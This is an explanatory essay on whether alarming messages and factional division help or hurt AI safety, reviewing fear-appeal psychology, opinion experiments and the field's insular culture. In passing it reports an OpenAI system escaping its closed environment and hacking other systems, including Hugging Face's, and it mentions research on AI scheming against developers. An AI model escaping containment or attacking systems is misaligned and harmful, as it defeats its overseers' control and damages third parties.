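# Fear and group division in AI safety: effects on cooperation and on the growth of the field

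## What are the claims about fear and division in AI safety?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious accidents, misuse or loss of control with advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field have publicly warned, often in alarming terms, that such systems pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics say this alarm does harm because frightened people give up or avoid the subject. They also say the field divides people into insiders who understand the danger and outsiders who do not, which turns potential allies into opponents. Psychologists were studying how people react to such messages and group divisions decades before these complaints were made about AI safety.

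### Who makes up the field

The field began among enthusiasts for the technology. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would outrun human understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenager on the list, wrote around 1998 that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the interim meaning of life. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make an AI benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. His readers gathered on LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning that took human-level AI seriously well before most academics did. A second strand came from effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford philosophy that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving),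 started out sceptical, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy nevertheless made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. (Justen's own employer, a centre for AI journalism, takes money from the same funder.)

The companies grew out of the same circles. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to their first major investor in 2010, and in 2021 seven senior staff left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, to found Anthropic. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning about AI too, and campaign groups collected signatures for a pause. The community now includes forum writers, academics, company staff, funders and campaigners, and they often quarrel. Some see Anthropic as the cautious company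 that might prevent a disaster, while others call it hypocritical for building what it warns against.

### The factions, as the press drew them

In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development, and news organisations began to publish guides to the quarrel. The most detailed, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), has roughly these camps:

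| Camp | What its members hold | Prominent people |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the tech right | AI should advance fast and with little regulation; the tech right adds that the United States must beat China | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| Populist right | AI companies threaten jobs, children and traditional values | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |
| Safetyists | Advanced AI could escape control and kill everyone | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
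| Effective altruists | Humanity's long-term welfare matters most, so catastrophic risks deserve funding | Holden Karnofsky, Dario Amodei |
| AI ethics | Society should deal first with harms that AI already causes, such as bias and surveillance | Timnit Gebru |
| AI as a normal technology | AI is powerful but ordinary, and neither utopia nor doom is coming | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

Other guides divide the field differently. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, has three groups: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle made up largely of big technology companies. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts executives by whether they want to slow down or speed up, with a separate heading for people who have shifted, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Amodei is thus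 an effective altruist in one guide, a doomer in another and an advocate of slowing down in a third. Texas Public Radio also counts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, while Justen describes his followers and Open Philanthropy's network as two camps with "open wounds" between them. Outsiders can miss a division that insiders feel keenly. Justen also denies that the "normal technology" view has a tribe, since nobody holds conferences or spends millions to build a community around it. Sharing an opinion doesn't make people a group, so it doesn't by itself create group loyalty.

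The two most common labels, "doomer" and "accelerationist", can be misleading. "Doomer" is mostly an insult. Texas Public Radio reports that rival factions use it to deride effective altruists, and Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The word also conflates a belief about how likely catastrophe is with a feeling of hopelessness, though many people called doomers campaign because they think catastrophe can be avoided. Accelerationists coined the name "effective accelerationism" for themselves on Twitter in late 2022, and Justen reports that fewer people claim it now than at its peak in 2024. Journalists and opponents still use the accelerationist label, and they apply it more widely than its inventors did. eNCA places the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the accelerationists because he thinks warnings of existential danger are overblown,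 but a person can hold that view without wanting to build AI faster.

### How frightening messages work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. The best-known theory of when fear appeals succeed is the extended parallel process model. *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed it to explain why more fear had made messages more persuasive in many earlier studies, while in others frightening messages had failed or backfired.

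*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how people respond to warnings. They first judge the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the message has no effect. If it seems serious, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). When perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat, people try to control the danger, as when someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen wears it. When perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying or minimising the threat, or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

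Witte called the crossover the critical point. If efficacy stays at a middling level while the threat grows, people at first become readier to act, because they still feel able to cope. Past the critical point, the same increase in threat makes them give up. The model therefore predicts that a warning can become less useful as it becomes more frightening, even if it is accurate, and that the remedy is better information about what to do. Reassurance does not provide that information. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a French poll that Witte cites, taken near two nuclear power stations, 40% of people wanted to know what measures would protect the public in an accident, while only 11% wanted information about accident risks.

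The evidence supports a milder version of the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants and compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a weaker one or none. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 moderate. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. Efficacy statements therefore helped, but messages without them did not backfire, as the strong form of the theory says they should. Across 21 samples, highly frightening messages performed about as well as moderately frightening ones, which neither side of the argument would expect.

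A stricter test gave a result closer to Witte's claim. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions. In the six studies that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are few, but their design is the right one for the question, whereas the larger analysis compared messages across studies that may have differed in other ways. Both results can be true if frightening messages change opinions fairly easily but change behaviour only when people see something worth doing.

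Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, then examined which kind of efficacy mattered. In 158 comparisons, fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they told people that the recommended response would work. Telling people that they were capable of carrying it out made no measurable difference. If this carries over to AI, campaigners will need to show that a treaty or a safety law would reduce the danger, and encouraging supporters to believe in themselves will not be a substitute.

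It is uncertain whether this finding carries over to AI safety. Most of the research concerns health, and only 13 of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected dealt with the environment or society. The average effect in those samples was 0.24, and the margin of error around it extended almost to zero. An individual can get vaccinated but can't do anything comparable about advanced AI, because voting, lobbying and protest work only if many others join in. The model's categories are also harder to apply to AI. Witte classed angry protests by people living beside a nuclear reactor with denial, as a way of controlling fear, but for a campaigner protest may be the action that the message recommends.

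Fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-time actions as for repeated ones (0.43 against 0.21). By analogy, this suggests that fear will persuade people to sign a statement more readily than to commit to a career in AI safety. The only negative average in the same team's main breakdown, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that gave them self-esteem. That estimate rests on 18 samples and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is not evidence that such messages backfire. Still, an engineer at an AI company who is proud of building AI systems, and who hears that they may kill everyone, is in a similar position to the people who received those messages.

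### How groups turn a disagreement into a conflict

The complaint about division rests on a second body of psychology. Around 1970 Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol told schoolboys that they had been divided into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but had actually assigned them at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys had no history of conflict and could not give money to themselves, yet most of them favoured their own group. Many accepted a smaller sum for their group when this put it further ahead of the other. Tajfel and John Turner later explained such results with social identity theory, according to which people draw part of their self-esteem from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others.

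The experiments show how little it takes to produce favouritism, but a boy who gives a stranger a few pence less doesn't necessarily hate him or refuse to work with him. Favouritism needs a further process to produce hostile camps, and political scientists have described one, which they call sorting. Take three questions: whether advanced AI could cause extinction, whether the law should deal first with present harms such as bias, and whether governments should restrict the sale of advanced chips. Yes-or-no answers to these give eight possible combinations. In an unsorted population people hold all eight, and anyone's opponent on one question is likely to be an ally on another. In a sorted population nearly everyone holds one of two combinations, so one answer is usually enough to infer the other two and which side a person is on. This can happen without anyone's opinions becoming more extreme.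 The political scientist Lilliana Mason has argued that sorting in American politics makes people angrier at their opponents even where their positions remain moderate.

Opinion on AI shows signs of sorting into camps, but the sorting looks far from complete. Justen compares the debate to sports fandom, with one side cheering when a new model disappoints and the other jeering, and he thinks every tribe has its echo chambers and status signals. This is an insider's observation, not backed by measurements. He adds that knowing a person's group is not enough to know their exact beliefs. Political alliances also suggest that people have not yet sorted into two camps with fixed sets of views. In September 2026 Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same conference to demand restrictions on AI, but they disagreed sharply over China. Texas Public Radio reported that Sanders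 wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut it off from American AI technology.

### Frightening is not the same as false

People arguing about fear in AI safety often conflate two objections to a warning, namely that it frightens its audience and that it is false. Sacks seems to make both when he dismisses calls for more safety as fearmongering. The two objections need different evidence, and answering one does not settle the other.

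A warning can be sound and still frighten hardly anyone. In 1988 American health authorities advised some 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground and causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap, and experts considered the danger severe. Yet Witte recounts that the public barely responded, because people assumed their own homes were safer than average. Conversely, a false alarm can be extremely persuasive.

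The distinction also limits what the psychology can prove about AI. Experts in health research usually agree on how dangerous a hazard is, so a smoker who plays down the risk of cancer is in denial. Experts on AI disagree about the danger, so a person who calls a warning of extinction exaggerated may be managing their fear, or may have weighed the argument and found it weak. Both reactions could produce the same answer on a questionnaire. According to eNCA, accelerationists accuse doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. Witte's model would class this suspicion of being manipulated as a defence against fear, but the accusation could still be correct.

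### The claims to be tested

Four claims follow from all this, and they are separate enough that some could be right and others wrong.

- Fear repels the public. On Witte's model this should happen where people take the threat seriously and see no response that would work; if the larger meta-analysis is the better guide, frightening messages should merely persuade less in that case.
- Fear harms the field's own members, by distressing them, clouding their judgement or putting off people who might have joined.
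- Division stops researchers, companies and governments from cooperating. To establish this one has to show that group loyalty did the work, since people also refuse to cooperate because their interests conflict or because they have honestly reached different conclusions.
- Shared fear unites. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival companies, all voiced support, as The New York Times reported. A common danger can give competitors a reason to act together, provided that they perceive the same danger and do not mainly fear one another.

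## Does frightening people about AI win their support?

Frightening messages about AI usually make people somewhat more worried, and experiments so far give little evidence that they repel the public. It is less clear whether they win support, because people who come to believe in the danger don't necessarily rank it above other problems or do anything about it. Hardly any of the experiments isolate fear. Most compare a text about extinction with a text on another subject or with no text, so they measure the effect of reading about extinction rather than the effect of a frightening tone.

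### Belief in the danger

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

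The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3, roughly as if a quarter of readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't changed their answer. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale, and it was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so a person who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but probably won't has no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after Study 1 and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

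Longer texts have an effect too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it hardly does. To check that reading could shift opinion at all, they gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it hadn't, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

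A live audience seemed to move much further. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went on largely unimpeded (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

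Those medians exaggerate the change. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (70% of American voters had agreed in a 2023 poll), so the figure had little room to rise. It reached 96%. Of about 180 attendees, only 89 answered both surveys, and the 40 who answered only the first may include people who left unpersuaded. Kestin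 and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from a wish to please the speaker or the effect of sitting for an hour among worried people. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the paper, which is another reason for caution, although the polling was anonymous. Still, 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

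Newcomers accounted for most of the change. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though two people are too few to show that experts become more sceptical. Wilson ran a pilot study with a three-minute article explaining superintelligence, and likewise reports that 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. If this pattern holds, any single warning should have less effect as the arguments become familiar.

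A master's dissertation at Oxford comes closest to isolating the effect of fear. Its author, who described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or because it got out of control. One discussed only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

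The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one raised it the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which resembles the suspicion of the messenger that Witte described, but here it only weakened the article's effect.

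These gains are about what the older research would lead one to expect. The large meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had a modest positive effect on average. Its experiments date from between 1962 and 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), so none of them could have dealt with the present debate about AI. Still, warnings about AI do not seem to have very different effects.

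### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics worry instead that extinction warnings do win people's support, but for the wrong cause. In 2023, the AI ethics researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and a Nature editorial made the same argument that year. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis. If it were true, people who had read the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

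The table gives the difference between those two groups. An adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating of present harms | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
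|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they occur | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
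| Their impact if they occur | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance, which on its own is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason is that it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement about present harms, whereas participants in Study 2 rated just one. The estimate in Study 3 was slightly positive, and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a difference between the countries remains possible.

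The one clearly significant result was in the opposite direction. In Study 1, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms as well. The control group read nothing, so any bad news about AI might have had the same effect. In Study 3, participants in all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones, and reading five headlines did little to change that. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

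Hoes and Gilardi have therefore made one version of the complaint look implausible, that people who start to fear extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. But critics are also concerned about institutions. A survey respondent can raise two ratings at once, while a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. An experiment on headline readers cannot show how legislators or funders divide their time and money.

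### Support for regulation and for a pause

Johanna asked participants whether they would support a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines in the United States. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so it is unclear which raised support most. An automatically generated summary under the forum post nevertheless credits the hopeful article with creating the most support for regulation.

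The hopeful article did slightly better, apparently because its readers were more confident that regulation would be effective and found the article more credible. That matches what Bigsby and Albarracín found, mostly in health research. Fear seems to have helped too, since participants who reported more of it were more in favour of the agency. But the fear may not have come first. Participants described their feelings after reading an article, and those who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to say that it had frightened them.

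The effects on support for a six-month pause in some AI development were clearer. The frightening article increased support the most, and feelings of hope reduced it. This makes sense, since someone who has just read about promising safety work has less reason to want development stopped. Campaigns for a pause and for a regulator may therefore need different messages.

All of this evidence comes from a student project that used one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna acknowledges these weaknesses, admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks readers to be cautious.

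Alarming material may also weaken people's confidence in the remedy. Readers of the Doomsday packet became less confident that safety testing could prevent harm, and Hou and colleagues put the odds in favour of a real change at about 37 to 1. This should concern campaigners, because testing is part of many proposals for regulating AI, and on Witte's model a warning needs a remedy that people believe in. But the evidence is weaker than the odds suggest. The surveys before and after the reading contained different questions about testing, in the same order for everybody, and the later questions may have prompted gloomier answers.

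People may not need to fear a catastrophe to support safety policies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August, in which participants used dials to register their reactions to a script in real time. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included federal testing, compulsory reports of dangerous incidents and a way to switch systems off in a crisis.

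The script was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. In July it cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI system that had escaped its closed environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and according to Engagious the change had a sizeable persuasive effect. Engagious gives no figures for that effect, and it had also changed other parts of the script, such as by conceding that the risks sounded like science fiction. Even so, the result suggests an answer to the credibility problem in the Oxford study, which is to describe an event that has already happened, since this can frighten people even if they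 don't trust the person warning them.

A larger survey suggests that people agree more with appeals to responsibility than with alarm. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed Americans statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. Fewer (44%) agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI is working against ordinary workers and undermining America, and only 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The alarmed statement therefore won more agreement than the enthusiastic one. But the statements differ in much more than tone; Hawley, for example, also attacks a rich elite. Toscano and Stone also wrote for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

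Their questions about legal liability are more telling because they cover both a familiar harm and an exotic one. Seventy per cent of voters wanted companies to be liable if their AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% wanted them to be liable if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters may think the second event much less likely, but they were about as willing to make companies liable for it.

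### Willingness to act

Messages about extinction do badly against messages about other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

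The team members are advocates who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wanted to find out how to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Since they consider extinction a real danger, they had no obvious motive to make warnings about it look ineffective. But they did have a strategy to recommend, which is to win laws by campaigning on everyday harms and then extend those laws to catastrophic ones. They acknowledge that the second step may never happen, for example if legislators respond to suicides linked to chatbots with only age limits.

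Their method has limits that matter for the claim about repelling people. Participants chose between messages, which produces a ranking, and even the lowest-ranked message can still persuade. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Each theme also had only three messages. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the remaining messages as best about as often as worst. The result for extinction could also depend on wording, though its low rank in so many groups makes this less likely.

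Jobs are also a difficult theme for campaigners. People in the team's focus groups cared deeply about their work but seldom connected it with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction did so badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other fields. They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They argue that many viewers in 1983 remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not remote to them in the way that an AI takeover is now.

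If remoteness is the obstacle, making a risk feel close should increase support for acting on it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine* on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. Participants used an AI writing system to write stories about their own lives in which cuts to research training had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months, or a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same issue, this made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but by only 0.16 in the one on science funding, so making a risk feel closer does not always raise support for policy by much.

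Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected opinions to shift more on satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also used more sensitive questions in that experiment, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In the science-funding experiment, opinions shifted mainly among people who knew little about the subject, much as they did at Harvard. If political division matters as much as Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect, personal stories about AI will become less persuasive as AI becomes a partisan subject.

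Many voters already think AI is likely to cause human extinction but don't treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction was likely and still put other issues first. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought it was likely. Some of them may be pushing the thought away, as Witte's model would predict. Others may think extinction is a long way off, or that their vote can't affect it, or they may have ticked "likely" without much reflection. We can't use a poll to separate these groups, and each would need a different message.

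### Why the results can all be true

The studies appear to disagree, but they can all be right because they measure different kinds of support. A father might read about extinction, raise his rating of the danger from three to four, and agree that the government should test AI systems. Given four petitions, he might then sign the one about chatbots and children. Hoes and Gilardi would record the higher rating as a success, Engagious would count him as a supporter of safety policy, and Trippenbach and colleagues would conclude from his choice of petition that extinction had failed to move him.

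The studies measure responses that require different amounts of effort or sacrifice. Giving a higher rating takes no effort, and approving of a law that somebody else will write and enforce takes very little. Ranking AI among one's two main issues means leaving out something else, such as the cost of living, and joining a campaign takes up evenings. Fear appeals about health similarly affect behaviour less than opinions. Researchers have barely studied the more demanding responses to fear about AI. Johanna found that both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more inclined to read about the risks and discuss them over the following six months, but these were intentions, and no one checked whether the conversations took place.

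No one in these studies had to cooperate with a rival, either. The participants were online volunteers, voters and people at a book talk. An engineer deciding whether to share safety research with a competitor, or an official deciding whether to trust another government's promises, knows more than they do and answers to an employer. The closest evidence about such people comes from the ten self-described experts at Harvard, who only estimated a probability. A warning that alarms voters might have no effect on professionals, or might irritate them. It might also lead the public to press them to work together. Nobody has yet run an experiment that could show which of these happens.

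## What do fear and group loyalty do inside the field?

Many people who work on AI safety have spent years reading and talking about catastrophe, mostly with others who do the same. Almost all the evidence on how this affects them is personal testimony. There is better evidence on how the field's closeness affects its work.

### Fear among members

Valentine, who joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, criticised its reliance on fear in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025). He accepts that the danger from AI is real, but objects that for about two decades the community has tried to frighten people into giving money, frightening others or researching alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Alarm is useful in a burning house, which people must leave within minutes, but Valentine compares AI risk to a house that sinks into quicksand over decades. Nobody can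 sustain an emergency response for that long, so the occupants end up exhausted and no safer.

He thinks people burn out when a problem seems desperate and nothing they do makes a visible difference. He also blames fear for dishonesty about what projects are for, a belief that the ends justify the means, and contempt for outsiders, whom some members call "normies" or "NPCs" (non-player characters, which no person controls in a video game). If he is right, fear is one cause of the division that critics complain about. A terrified person who sees most others carrying on as usual may stop seeing them as worth persuading.

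Valentine also suggests, more speculatively, that some members carry pain from early childhood and express it by talking about doom. When others agree that things are terrible, they feel heard but not comforted, so the talk escalates. Valentine admits that this would be hard to disprove, and people can explain away almost any opinion the same way. For example, *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes both the claim that researchers deny the danger because it unsettles them and the claim that prominent men warn of it because cleverer machines threaten their status.

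The main reply to Valentine is that fear is apt if the danger is real. An emotion is apt when its object merits it, as when a pedestrian fears a car coming straight at him. If advanced AI may kill everyone, a person who feels afraid has understood the situation, and it would be a mistake to treat the fear as a symptom. Fear can also respond to evidence. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* recounts how its writer read a bleak essay by Yudkowsky in 2022, found it intellectually convincing and did little about it. Extinction began to feel plausible to the writer only after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

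But fear can be justified and still be a bad state to work in. A patient with heart disease has good reason to be afraid, but daily panic won't help him choose a treatment. Valentine accepts that the danger is real, so he and his critics disagree about whether alarm leads to worse decisions. LessWrong members have argued about this for years. Some recognise themselves in his description, while others say they expect AI to kill everyone and don't feel panicked. Others point out that people have always done important work while afraid, so nobody needs to overcome fear first. Researchers could test whether fear worsens decisions by giving the same problems to frightened and calm teams, but apparently no one has.

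There also seems to be no survey of stress, burnout or departures among AI safety workers. Forum posts are a poor substitute, because people who broke down and recovered are more likely to write about it than those who coped or left quietly. Resignations are also hard to interpret as signs of burnout. Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, but people who resign in protest aren't necessarily burnt out.

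Valentine proposed that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, the community should reconsider its focus on doom. One reader replied that most people he knows who expect powerful AI soon expect it in roughly 2032 to 2037, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. That is a good objection to the date, and the Hugging Face attack has also made 2028 less likely to feel like 2025. But the objection doesn't answer the point about exhaustion. If the critical years are further off, people will have to keep going for longer, and constant alarm will exhaust them more.

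### What closeness makes possible

The field's social ties are better documented than its members' feelings. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its central claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. It illustrates this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The same community has then influenced her friendships, her career and her idea of what counts as good research.

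Relying on people and forums inside the field saves a lot of time. Alex Altair, who recently recruited for a small research team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that he has to vet a stranger but can just message someone he knows. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models. Researchers can get detailed comments on LessWrong far sooner. Funding is also concentrated. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the research and is Transformer's main funder.

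The drawback is that fewer outsiders check the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. They said they didn't know how to write such papers, were too busy, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The last answer is the most worrying. Talking only to colleagues makes sense if they include the people most likely to spot mistakes, but the researchers can't find out whether they do without asking outsiders.

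Some mistakes do seem to get through. Academics who research language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of scientists, quoted in Transformer, criticises research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They say most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI and may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour, much as researchers in the 1970s read too much into apes' use of language. These critics take the risk seriously but want better experiments.

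But some of the critics have their own approaches to defend, and every academic discipline has cliques. Safety researchers can also change their minds about a fashionable idea, as when Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work. And their isolation was only partly by choice. Krueger says that, until recently, most academics dismissed them as a fringe, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares the suspicion they met to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion.

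It's also unclear how much of this is group loyalty. Tajfel's schoolboys favoured their own group though they gained nothing by it, whereas Altair has a practical reason to prefer people he already knows, because hiring them saves him hours. A good applicant whom nobody knows may fare the same whichever the motive, but faster and fairer ways of assessing strangers would help with a vetting problem and do little about a dislike of outsiders.

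### Who joins

The field is not short of applicants, despite its frightening subject and closed social circle. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. These figures don't include people who were frightened away. But a shortage of places and mentors now seems to be limiting the number of researchers, which gives a few organisations great influence over who enters.

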